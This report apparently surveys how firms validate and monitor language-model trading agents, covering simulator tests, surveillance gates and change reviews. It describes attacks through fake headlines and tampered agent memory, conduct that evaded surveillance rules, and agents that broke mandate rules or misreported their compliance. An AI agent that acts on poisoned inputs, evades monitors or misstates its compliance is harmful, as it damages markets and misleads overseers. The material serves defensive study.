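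A daily check of positions is not enough for an agent with persistent memory, because the agent also stores beliefs that no broker's statement contains. Ren and colleagues give an invented example. On day 1 an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock and stores the belief that the outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5, within its limit of 3,000. The broker fills only 800 of the second order, so the agent's memory also overstates its holding by 200 shares. A check against the broker's records would reveal the missing shares but not the false belief, and the agent could act on that belief again the next week.

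In *TradeTrap*, researchers tampered with agents' stored state and other components. One agent lost 61% of its money, and another put almost its entire portfolio into a single position, without triggering conventional safeguards. False memories survived from one session to the next, so restarting the agent after an incident is not enough if the firm leaves the memory in place.

Repeatability is also poor. *Replayable Financial Agents* reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. An agent whose decisions vary can pass a test and later fail on the same input. If it makes a dangerous decision in 1% of runs on a given input, a validator who runs that input once has a 99% chance of missing it, and would need about 300 runs for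 a 95% chance of seeing it.

Vendors also update the models they host, sometimes without notice, so the version that is trading may not be the one staff validated. The firm has to identify the exact version in its validation record and check that the vendor still serves it.

A firm also cannot be sure how recent a model's information is. Vendors state a knowledge cut-off, the date at which the training data end. *HindsightBench* found that the actual cut-offs of models from 2026 were three to six months earlier than stated. An agent might therefore lack information about a share split two months before its stated cut-off, and treat the lower price as a crash. Another study in the survey, *Total Recall?*, found that on a typical day models indicate that they have economic data that nobody has released yet.

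### When a backtest contains the future

A backtest runs a strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. The result has look-ahead bias if the strategy uses information that nobody had at the time. With an ordinary model, a reviewer can look for this information in the data feed. A language model may itself contain such information, because it was trained on text written after the test period. For example, an agent that sells shares in a test set in February 2020 may be using what it learned about the pandemic in training.

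*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when reading company earnings calls from 2019. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help. Hiding names and dates is not a reliable fix either, because *The Memorization Problem* found that models can work them out from small clues.

The size of the bias depends on the task. In *Profit Mirage*, the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the model's knowledge cut-off, though some of that fall may have come from a change in the market. *ChronoGPT-Instruct* avoids this problem by comparing models over the same period, using a separate model for each year, trained only on text published by then. These models reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two models without that restriction scored 1.53 and 1.76. At least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictive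 power was therefore genuine. An earlier project of the same kind, *ChronoBERT*, found only a modest bias when predicting next-day returns from news. Glasserman and Lin even got better results in the training period after removing company names from headlines, because GPT-3.5's general knowledge of the companies had hurt the results more than hindsight had helped them.

Look-ahead bias can lead a firm to set its limits too loosely, as well as to overestimate profit. Suppose a firm sets its agent's position limit so that the worst loss in a backtest is tolerable. If the agent's training data covered the crashes in the backtest and it sold before each one, the worst loss might be $100,000, but the same limit could allow a loss of $1 million in a crash that its training data didn't cover.

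A reviewer can insist on results from after the cut-off, preferably with a gap, and check that the vendor didn't update the model during the test. Such results are clean but scarce. *DeepFund*, for instance, tested nine models for 24 trading days. Only one made money, and the S&P 500 fell 6.9% over the same period. The test was far too short to judge a strategy's profit, and it covered only one kind of market.

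### Whether validation can be adapted to agents

Harker (2026) is optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's November framework also builds on existing practice. According to Morrison Foerster, it treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for AI, but lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to models that change quickly or give varying answers. Whatever the technology, a firm should still know why its agent is expected to work, whether it does, and who can get it changed.

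Sceptics doubt that the procedures also carry over. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that US regulators left generative AI out because it is changing too fast for any fixed framework, though it adds that existing risk management expectations still apply. *From Algorithms to Agents* argues that model risk management fits agents least well, because their answers vary and vendors change them. Published research hasn't yet shown that this problem can be solved. Ren and colleagues looked for studies that record five things about each decision, and found none that recorded more than three. The five are the inputs, the stated reasoning, the link from that reasoning to the order, the version of the model, and any human intervention.

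Better records would solve part of the problem, and a firm can start keeping them now. It's harder to see how to solve the shortage of time. The example agent is allowed to use up its cap on at most one day in 250. To show at 95% confidence that it meets this limit, using live trading alone, the firm would need about 750 trading days without such an event, or three years. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, the firm gets only about 125 days with each version. Even if the cap is never used up in that time, the firm can rule out only rates above about one day in 42. Some evidence from the old version may apply to the new one, but the firm would have to show that the two behave alike.

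Validation is probably worth doing, but it can't justify the same limits for an agent as for a stable model with a long record. The firm can instead set its limits for the worst model its evidence hasn't ruled out. If the agent might use up its cap on one day in 42, the cap has to be low enough that reaching it disturbs the price no more than about one time in 24, instead of one time in four. The firm can raise the cap later if the same version is still running and the evidence has improved.

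## Testing the policy before live trading

Gathering evidence about one agent from three years of live trading is slow, and a simulator can produce thousands of trading sessions much faster. How much these simulated sessions prove depends on which faults the test can reveal. An agent can pass some of the required tests even if its policy would let it severely damage the market.

### What each kind of test can reveal

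EU rules require conformance tests, stress tests and scenario analysis, according to ESMA. A firm can analyse scenarios by replaying past trading days or simulating a market, then run a small pilot with real money.

| Test | What it can reveal | Bearing on adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Whether the firm's software and the exchange's systems handle each other's messages correctly | Almost none |
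| Capacity | Whether the systems keep working at twice their recent peak | Indirect, because overloaded controls react late |
| Replay of stressed days | Which orders the agent sends in a crisis, and which of them the limits stop | Partial, because the recorded prices don't react to the agent |
| Simulation with a reacting market | How far the agent's orders move the price, and what happens next | Direct, if the simulated market is realistic enough |
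| Small live pilot | Real trades, delays and staff responses | Direct, but only for small orders and common problems |

Conformance matters because a kill switch is useless if the exchange can't read the cancellation. But the first version of the example policy, which allowed a possible loss of $150 million, could have passed a conformance test without error.

In a capacity test, the systems must cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that this is fairly easy to test for messages and harder for trades, which pass through every system from order creation to post-trade processing. For trades, it asks for a reasonable level of assurance. If overload slows the loss check in the revised policy from once a second to once every ten seconds, the agent can overshoot its loss limit by $50,000 instead of $5,000.

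A fault can also produce far more orders than the recent peak. A test at twice a normal day's volume would not have covered the number of orders that Knight Capital's router sent. A firm should also test its systems at the highest rate its policy allows. At five orders a second, that is 117,000 orders in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

The firm can replay a stressed day by feeding the agent the recorded prices and news and counting how often each limit stops it. The reviewer can also alter the record, for example by adding invented news. In *AutoRedTrader*, an experiment covered in the survey by Ren and colleagues, 69% of invented news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Replay is a weaker test when the agent uses a language model, which may have learned about that day in training. It also can't show harm to the market, because the recorded price won't move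 even if the agent sells 200,000 shares into a crash.

Published tests of trading agents often leave out basic details. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies that tested an agent's trades in a real or simulated market. Only 47 reported transaction costs, 47 explained how orders would be filled, and 50 reported splitting their data by date so that later data couldn't leak into development. A vendor who cites such a study should be able to supply the missing details.

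Letting the market react can reverse a test's result. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first tested three language models, each trading a single position, and all three sold everything after one fake headline. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make decisions the same way. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. Even without fake news, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Replaying the day with one agent would have shown only one sale at the recorded price.

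Wang and Saxena also tested controls. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. Hard loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, which operated outside the language model, removed both effects. This kind of test bears directly on whether a policy is adequate because it compares the harm with and without a particular rule.

### TradeGauntlet

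Nandi and colleagues built TradeGauntlet, a simulator that tests what controls prevent and what they cost. Its market is an order book with three price levels on each side and ten lots (units of quantity) waiting at each level. The software draws the random price changes before trading starts, so the researchers can rerun the same market with a different control. In some sessions, prices also react to the agent, rising when more orders are waiting to buy than to sell and falling when fewer are.

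The traders were two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to make a market, which means continually offering both to buy and to sell, while holding no more than 30 lots. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The markets included sudden price jumps, reversals and withdrawals of other traders' orders. Model fees for all 1,680 sessions came to $18.60.

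The researchers compared three levels of control:

- With no gate, only a limit on the agent's position applied.
- The per-order gate also rejected any order larger than twice the quantity usually waiting at the best price, any order at a third price level on the same side, and any order that would trade against one of the agent's own.
- The aggregate gate added a cap on the total quantity the agent had waiting on each side.

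Both gates also included the cancellation throttle described earlier. Haiku traded under all three levels of control, but Sonnet traded only without a gate and with the aggregate gate.

Detection is the share of sessions in which a surveillance rule raised an alert. Prevention concerns how much a strategy can still gain, under a given control, from the market's reaction to its orders. To measure that gain, the researchers run the strategy twice on the same price path and subtract:

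D = final wealth when prices react − final wealth when they don't.

D is the difference between a strategy's final wealth in a market that reacts to it and in one that doesn't. If the strategy ends with 30 units in the first and 18 in the second, D is 12. A control that lowers D to 5 removes more than half of the gain from the market's reaction. D alone doesn't identify manipulation, because some legitimate market makers also gain from the reaction. The drawbacks of a control are lost or worse legitimate trading and false alerts.

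Neither model caused an alert on the buying task. The table gives the results for market making. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the number of lots bought and the number sold.

| Model and prompt | Alerts, no gate | Alerts, aggregate gate | Fills, no gate | Fills, aggregate gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 sessions | 0 of 120 | 13.3 lots | 14.0 lots |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
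| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

Every alert came from the agent trading with itself, and the gates removed all of them. Across both prompts, the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots, or about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders and 9 exceeded the cap. Rejection counts don't translate exactly into lost trades, but a firm that mainly wanted to stop self-trading could probably keep the self-trading check, relax the limit on price levels and recover much of the lost trading.

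The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points with no detectable loss of fills. With the same reminder, Haiku filled 2.8 fewer lots and showed no detectable benefit, so a firm can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another. The researchers left out of their comparisons the sessions in which the model gave at least one reply that the software couldn't read, about 7% of the total, which may have biased the results a little.

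A 12-minute session is also too short to show the throttle's full effect, because the throttle counts cancellations over half an hour. Nandi and colleagues tested this with a simple program that makes markets in large quantities. The aggregate gate cut the program's trading by about 14% in 12-minute sessions and by 75% in one-hour sessions.

### Zero alerts behind a gate

The gates prevent self-trading, and a policy deserves credit for including one. But the absence of alerts behind the gate is not evidence that the agent behaves well, because even the worst agent would trigger none.

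Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent never tries to trade with itself, while a careless one tries in a third of its sessions, about as often as Sonnet did without a gate or a reminder. With no gate, ten clean sessions would reduce the probability that the agent is careless from 50% to less than 2%. With the gate, every session is clean for both kinds of agent, so the probability is still 50% after a thousand sessions.

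A numerical limit can cause the same problem less obviously. One of the surveillance rules raises an alert only if the agent's waiting orders reach three times the usual quantity at the best price, but the aggregate gate stops them at twice that quantity. If the usual quantity is 10 lots, the gate blocks anything above 20 and the alert requires 30, so the alert can never be raised. A surveillance program that was switched off would have produced the same result. Nandi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the gate's limit is below the alert's threshold.

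A task can also make alerts impossible. All four of the study's alert patterns require the agent to act on both sides of the market, so an agent that only buys can't trigger any of them. The absence of alerts on the buying task is therefore weak evidence too.

A reviewer can learn more from the orders the agent attempted. Sonnet's 16 rejected self-trades show that it kept attempting such trades while the gate blocked them. A gate can fail, so the firm also needs to know how the agent behaves without one. It can find out by switching the gate off in the simulator, where this harms nobody.

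An automated search found conduct that the surveillance rules missed. Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to look for such conduct, and it refused in all 240 rounds. The refusals are reassuring about Sonnet under one prompt, but a person or another program could still find such conduct.

The researchers then trained a statistical detector on examples. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions containing the conduct that the search had found, but also 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate large market maker. It flagged none of 400 sessions of other legitimate programs. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the detector would catch other kinds of misconduct, because the training examples came from the same family as the test cases. If one session in 1,000 involved misconduct and the detector always caught it, a firm with market makers like this one would investigate about 150 legitimate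 sessions for each session with misconduct.

The aggregate cap only partly stopped the conduct from being profitable. It removed roughly 40% of the gain from the market's reaction, though this figure is imprecise because it compares the best results of different searches. Halving the cap removed about 60% to 67% of that gain, but it shut the large market maker out almost entirely, and a program that buys on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order. A firm choosing between these caps has to decide how much legitimate trading to give up, and that decision sets δ in the earlier formula.

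### How realistic the simulated market is

All the figures for prevention depend on how strongly prices react, so Nandi and colleagues tested that assumption in several ways. They first estimated the reaction from one day of trading in five Nasdaq stocks in June 2012. The estimates depended heavily on the unit. Measured against half the gap between the best buying and selling prices, the reaction was 0.48 for Microsoft and 0.02 for Apple. In ticks, the smallest steps in which a price can move, it was 0.24 and 0.13. Microsoft's price therefore appears to react more than twenty times as strongly as Apple's in the first unit, but less than twice as strongly in ticks.

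Another test used ABIDES, a separate simulator in which 1,116 trading programs react to one another and nobody sets the price response in advance. Small orders waiting near the best price moved the ABIDES price about as much as the Microsoft and Intel estimates predicted. Orders six times as large moved it no further after one second. TradeGauntlet therefore probably exaggerates the effect of large orders and the benefit of capping them.

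Real prices were also two to four times as volatile over a minute as the simulated ones. When the researchers substituted real price paths, conduct that had not triggered the surveillance rules in the calm simulated market triggered them in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. Volatile prices can therefore change which conduct the rules flag as well as how the agent behaves.

Simulation is still useful, because the firm doesn't need to know which price response is right if a limit prevents most of the harm under every plausible one. But if the limit does so only under the response the firm chose, the result mostly reflects that choice. A reviewer should ask for results under several price responses, including at least one in which the agent's orders move the price further than the firm expects.

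### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a firm simulates 3,000 sessions and none of them ends in harm. If each session fails with probability p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the chance of a failure is about 0.1% per session. If each session represents a trading day, that still allows up to a 22% chance of a failure in 250 trading days, as mentioned earlier. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a day takes about 30,000 clean sessions, and even that allows up to a 2.5% chance of a failure in a year.

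Shorter test sessions provide weaker evidence. A trading day contains more than 32 sessions of 12 minutes, so 3,000 sessions amount to about 92 days. If the chance of failure is bounded at 0.1% per session, the policy could still fail on about 3% of days. To show that the daily chance of failure is below 0.1%, a firm using 12-minute sessions would need about 97,000 of them.

If one of the 3,000 sessions fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. After correcting the fault, the firm has to restart the count from zero and run the test on new market paths, because an agent adjusted until it passes on particular paths may do no better on others.

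The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. In TradeGauntlet, Haiku's 1,440 sessions used only 30 market paths, with 48 sessions on each. An agent that handles a path badly will probably do so again when the firm reruns that path with a slightly different prompt. Nandi and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole paths instead of single sessions.

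A standard correction gives the effective number of independent sessions:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where N is the total, m is the number of sessions on each path and r is the correlation between them. With 3,000 sessions on 30 paths and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 275, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the outcome depends entirely on the path, the firm has really run 30 tests and can rule out only failure rates above 9.5%.

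Live records have the same weakness. The agents studied by Naja and colleagues could each hold several positions at once, and from May each agent ran twice in parallel. In 31% of cases, the second copy opened a position while the first already held one in the same asset and direction. The agents' 2,627 trades therefore provide much less evidence than 2,627 independent trades would.

Unrepresentative markets can be a worse problem than related sessions, because running more sessions doesn't fix it. Suppose an agent never fails on a calm day but fails on one stressed day in ten, and one day in 50 is stressed. It has a 39% chance of failing at least once in a year. A simulator that produces only calm days will never show a failure, and after 30,000 sessions the firm will report an upper bound of 0.01% on the daily failure rate when the true rate is 0.2%.

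A firm can test stressed days separately. After 300 independent stressed sessions without a failure, it can say that the agent fails on at most about 1% of such days. If 2% of days are stressed, they add at most about 0.02% to the daily chance of failure. This method takes far fewer sessions than waiting for stressed days to turn up at random. However, it relies on the firm's estimate of how common stressed days are, and on its simulated crises resembling the next real one.

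The simulator must also be able to produce each harm in the coverage table. If it never freezes the price feed, no number of sessions will show what the agent does with an old price.

### Whether language-model traders keep to their mandates

Experiments from 2026 suggest that rules written in an agent's prompt influence language models, but that the models don't reliably follow them. Many firms will be tempted to put part of the trading policy in the prompt because it's easy to write and change there.

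In *LiveMACE*, five language models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with imaginary money at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026. They made decisions every four hours under rules that ranked hard limits above preferences, and a program checked their compliance. The pass rate on the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost identical returns of about 5.7%, although their pass rates were 68% and 88%.

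Many of the breaches came from arithmetic errors. The models took into account the limit on how much of one asset they could hold, but made mistakes when combining their existing holdings, the new order and the price change. Software does this calculation easily, which is a good reason not to leave it to the models.

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Each session started with $100,000 and covered ten days, with three decisions a day. The rules imitated those of the US, China or Hong Kong, or were especially lax or strict. The researchers varied the goal in the prompt, such as making the most profit or trading within the rules, and asked the model to act as a cautious or an aggressive trader. A program rejected every order that broke a rule or that the account couldn't support.

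| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions with no orders | Orders rejected, leaving those sessions out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | About 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | About 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | About 23% |

Astra has the lowest rate in the second column partly because it often placed no orders, and Luo and colleagues counted those sessions as having no rejections. The last column, calculated from the other two, is a rough correction for this, and Claude Fable does slightly better than Astra there. A test of adherence therefore also has to report how often the model places orders.

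All three models had higher rejection rates with the aggressive persona, for example 14.6% against 3.2% for Astra. The comparison isn't exact, because the personas faced different price paths. A firm should still test the prompt it will use, since a few words about the trader's character may matter as much as the choice of model.

An agent's explanation of its own order can be unreliable. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen by 15.4%, beyond a daily limit of 10%, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The program blocked the sale. *ReguSim* can't show how such orders would have affected a market, because its prices don't react to orders and it fills every accepted order completely.

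Similar evidence comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), in which Barton, Constantakis and colleagues analysed agents that their own company runs for customers. Across 6,400 positions, most of them with imaginary money, the median agent used five times leverage (a position five times the size of the money behind it), both in the calmest markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a position when its losses have nearly used up that money. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth.

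The company told agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and to write the answer down before trading. Agents did this in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with the written figure ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without it. Barton and colleagues think this is because agents wrote the figure mostly when they were about to trade aggressively, not because writing it caused the losses.

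Customers could also set how often their agent traded, but the text of their strategy routinely overrode the setting. In the company's earlier service, the setting worked as a constraint. At the lowest setting, even insistent text raised trading only from 1.5% to 4% of decisions. The two services used different models and markets, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the company's software can determine which instruction takes precedence.

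*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that placebo feedback about risk could make an agent sound more aware of risk, and that false audit reports could make it too cautious. A reviewer who grades the agent's written reasoning may therefore reward it for talking about risk management rather than practicing it.

Training an agent on its mandate works better than these results might suggest, but not well enough to replace a hard limit. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) trained an agent that isn't a language model to follow portfolio rules, then removed every external check. The agent broke the mandate on 4.8% of days, or about 12 days a year, though its breaches were usually much smaller than those of agents trained without the rules. If every breach counted as harm, that rate would be 48 times the tolerance of one day in 1,000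 used earlier. The agent also earned about 41% over the test period, compared with 92% to 116% for the unconstrained agents.

These studies use different rules and count breaches differently, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. They do support one rule for the coverage table: an instruction in a prompt should not count as a control that prevents a harm. The instruction can still be worth having, because an agent that seldom tries to break its limits causes fewer interruptions and does less damage if a hard block fails.

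### Starting small with real money

A live pilot shows how orders fill, how long messages take, how many orders the limits wrongly block and whether staff answer the alerts. Simulated accounts can hide much of this. In Barton and colleagues' service, simulated accounts traded at the current price with no loss from their own orders moving it, paid none of the regular charges for holding a position, and were liquidated later than they would have been on the real exchange.

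A pilot can also expose mistakes in how the firm runs the agent. Naja and colleagues' agents began placing real orders on 21 July 2026, and the configuration flag that disabled their stops was on for 13 of the next 38 days. A simulation of the agents' decisions would not have found a wrong setting on the live system.

But a short pilot provides little evidence about rare events. After 20 days without harm, a firm can rule out only a daily chance of harm above about 14%. The pilot may also miss difficult conditions, since even the longer record of Naja and colleagues included only 34 high-volatility days out of 208. Small orders also don't show what large ones would do. The real trades in Barton and colleagues' record were worth between $14 and $2,000, while one order under the revised example policy can be worth $100,000.

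A pilot is most useful for checking the simulator. Before the pilot starts, the firm can record the simulator's predictions for prices, delays and blocked orders, then compare them with the results. If real orders of 200 shares move the price twice as far as predicted, the firm should correct the simulator and repeat the earlier tests before allowing larger orders. The example firm might start with a cap of 1,000 shares in any five minutes instead of 100,000, and raise it in steps only while the price moves about as far as the simulator predicted at each new size.

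## Reassessing the policy when something changes

A firm learns from its tests and pilot how one version of an agent behaves in the markets of one period. A policy that passed every test can become inadequate later, even if nobody edits it and the agent never breaks it. The set P of permitted order sequences stays the same, but more of those sequences become harmful, or the agent becomes more likely to produce the harmful ones.

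The same order moves the price further when the market is thinner, and the firm can lose more on the same position before anyone reacts when the market is more volatile. Retraining the agent or replacing its language model changes which orders it sends. Limits set for one stock may be far too loose if the agent starts trading a second, less active one.

### What counts as a material change

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. Firms must test again after each material change. ESMA gives six types in a non-exhaustive list, and the last column applies them to the example agent.

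| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | A new prompt makes it buy after a 2% fall instead of a 3% fall |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, order splitting, routing | It starts trading at once instead of waiting in the order book |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | It trades a second stock |
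| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers | The firm raises the five-minute cap |
| External dependencies | New suppliers or data feeds, changed systems or access | The vendor replaces the language model |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine learning components | The firm retrains the model that forecasts prices |

Every item on the list is something the firm or a supplier does. A fall in market volume isn't included, so a firm that reviews its policy only after a material change could miss it. ESMA covers this case separately by expecting firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions.

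Under the European Commission's rules, a person designated by senior management must review any material change before it goes live, and larger changes require a deeper review. The firm must also tell the traders in charge and its compliance and risk functions about any change to what its systems do, even if the change is not material.

Developers who want to release a change have a reason to call it minor, so it matters who classifies it. Some of the firms in the FCA's review looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others avoided the problem by having a senior manager approve every change. Some had no clearly documented definition of a material change.

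Calling every change material doesn't work well either, because reviewers who see too many changes will read each one less carefully. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reports evidence that the number of material changes to the models banks use to calculate their capital has strained EU supervisors' resources. The EBA describes rules that sort changes partly by a list of criteria and partly by how much a change reduces the bank's risk-weighted exposures, which determine its required capital. A trading firm could similarly combine ESMA's list with a measure of how much each change alters the agent's orders.

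### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. The warning closely follows the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), a policy statement on banks' models. Some firms objected that automatically repeating performance tests for models that recalibrate themselves would take a lot of computing and might be impractical for algorithmic trading, but the PRA kept the expectation. KPMG (2023) explains that banks have to assess the sum of these small changes over a sufficiently long period.

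Suppose the example firm reviews any single change to a limit of more than 5%. Each month, staff raise the limit on order size by 4%. No change is large enough for a review, but after a year the limit has risen from 2,000 shares to about 3,200. The firm would have noticed if it had measured

drift = (current value − last approved value) / last approved value.

A 10% review threshold would have triggered a review at the third increase, which put the limit 12.5% above the approved value. Only a full review should reset the approved value. If every routine update resets it, the firm is again comparing each version only with the previous one.

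Small increases in several limits can also compound. If staff raise the order rate, the order size and the width of the price collar by 10% each, the maximum loss from badly priced trades rises by 33%, from $5,000 a second to about $6,650. The firm should therefore measure drift in the maximum loss as well as in each limit.

No single number captures a change to a prompt or a model, so the firm has to measure how much the orders change. It can run the approved version on 100 recorded trading days, store the results, and then run each new version on the same days. It can usefully compare the largest purchase in any five minutes and the number of days on which the agent uses up its cap. A language model's answers vary, so the firm should run the approved version at least twice to see how much its orders differ by chance. It has to do these runs when it approves the version, because the vendor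 may later withdraw it.

This also answers much of the firms' objection about computing. After a small change, a firm can run only the comparison and postpone the full set of tests until the total drift passes the threshold.

### When to review

The thresholds in this schedule are illustrative, and a firm would have to choose its own.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Average volume or volatility over 20 days moves 25% from the approved figure | Limits on size, total trading and position; price collar |
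| The agent enters a new instrument or venue | Everything, as for a new agent |
| The firm changes the prompt or retrains a model, or the vendor replaces one | Drift in orders, then simulation and a new pilot if the drift is large |
| Staff change a limit or the kill switch | Loss bound, and a test of the control itself |
| The firm, or another firm with a similar agent, has an incident | Coverage table |
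| Three months pass without a review | All limits and statistics |

Many firms in the FCA's review already gave an algorithm entering a new market the same scrutiny as a new algorithm, even if it had run elsewhere for years. Some also added each new period of market stress to their test data soon after it happened.

The maximum time between reviews matters because slow changes may not set off an alarm. The yearly validation is too infrequent for limits based on volume. If volume falls by 5% a month, it will be 14% lower by a quarterly review and 46% lower by a yearly one. The firm also needs to decide what happens if a review is late. The safest rule is for the approval to lapse and the agent to return to its pilot limits.

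### Reading the statistics

If a control suddenly triggers more often, the market may have changed, or the agent may have. To find out which, the firm can run the approved version of the agent on the same month's data. If that version triggers the control just as often, the cause is probably the market.

Overrides show how people treat the controls. If staff granted all 40 requests to override a limit in a quarter, the limit may be too tight, or nobody may be reading the requests. The time spent on each decision helps to show which is true, since three seconds is too short to assess a blocked order.

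A near miss is an order that comes close to a limit without exceeding it, for example one for more than 1,800 shares when the limit is 2,000. If near misses become common while blocked orders remain rare, the agent may have learned to size its orders just below the limit. The firm should then check whether the agent is splitting large orders to get them past the limit.

The firm should compare losses with a forecast. Suppose it expected the example agent to reach its loss limit on one day in 500, but the agent did so twice in 60 days. If the forecast were right and the days were independent, the chance of at least two such days in that period would be about 0.7%. The firm should review the model before a third occurs, even if the loss rule worked properly both times.

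A control that never triggers is harder to interpret. If a well-set limit guards against a fault that occurs once in five years, it has about an 82% chance of not triggering in any given year, compared with 100% for a useless limit. If a reviewer initially considers the two equally likely, a year without triggers raises the probability that the limit is useless only from 50% to 55%.

The firm can learn more by causing faults in a simulator. It might add a zero to some orders, make the agent repeat others and freeze the price feed, then check whether the limit stops the agent before the price moves far. A limit that stops most of these faults in time is well set, even if it has never triggered in live trading. If it stops none, the firm should check whether another control always acts first, the limit is too loose, or the limit was never switched on.

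### If the stock's volume halves

Suppose the example stock's average daily volume falls from 2 million shares to 1 million, and the revised policy stays the same.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order (2,000 shares), as a share of daily volume | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Five-minute cap (100,000 shares), compared with the market's average five-minute volume | About 4 times | About 8 times |
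| Time to sell 200,000 shares at a tenth of market volume | 1 day | 2 days |
| Most the agent can lose per second on badly priced trades | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The last row doesn't change because the formula for the loss bound doesn't include volume. A firm that checked only its own possible loss would conclude that the policy was as good as before, even though the danger to other traders had grown.

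A common rule of thumb is that a purchase moves the price by roughly the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the purchase's share of daily volume. With a daily volatility of 1.5%, buying 100,000 shares used to move the price by about 0.34% and now moves it by about 0.47%. Halving the cap to 50,000 shares would bring the move back to 0.34%. If volatility has also risen to 2%, the cap has to fall to about 28,000. The rule gives a reasonable idea of how much to cut, but it works best for orders spread over hours, and a five-minute burst would probably move the price further.

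The chance of harm may grow faster than the price effect. In the earlier example, the agent could use up its cap on one day in 250, and would disturb the price on a quarter of those days. If it now disturbs the price on half of them, the policy allows harm on one day in 500, which is twice the tolerance.

Some limits can stay the same. The agent never needed orders above 1,500 shares, and orders began to disturb the price at 5,000. Even if that threshold has halved to 2,500, the limit of 2,000 is still below it and above what the agent needs. Cutting the limit to 1,000 would only block useful orders.

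The firm may also notice the change late. If volume halves overnight, the 20-day average takes ten trading days to fall by 25%. An automatic rule could reduce the cap in the meantime, for example by setting it at 5% of the average daily volume over the past five days, up to 100,000 shares.

### AllPath, an agent that revised its own rules

An AI agent could do some of this reviewing itself. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that did so on a paper account, which trades imaginary money at live market prices. Each of the agent's strategies is a file containing the reason for a position, the rules for buying and selling, and settings for who may authorise trades and whether the strategy is active. Every night the agent reviews the day and may propose changes to the reasons and the rules.

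Code then checks that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it, that the version number has gone up, and that the proposal doesn't change the settings. The agent also cannot alter the account's overall risk caps. Zhang ran the system first with human approval and then without it.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 11 to 27 August (two and a half weeks) | 27 August to 2 October (five weeks) |
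| Revisions from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Stopped by code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Time to a decision | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |

Both vetoed proposals were to buy more semiconductor shares near the market price after a rise. They passed every code check, but the operator believed the rally was part of a cycle and preferred to wait for lower prices. The study doesn't settle whether the operator was right about the market.

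The code checks a revision's form, not whether the new trading rule is sensible, so the fact that it rejected none of the 56 revisions is very little evidence of their quality. At the earlier rate of two vetoes in six, the operator would have stopped about 19 of them. But six proposals are too few to estimate that rate reliably, since they are consistent with anything from 4% to 78%.

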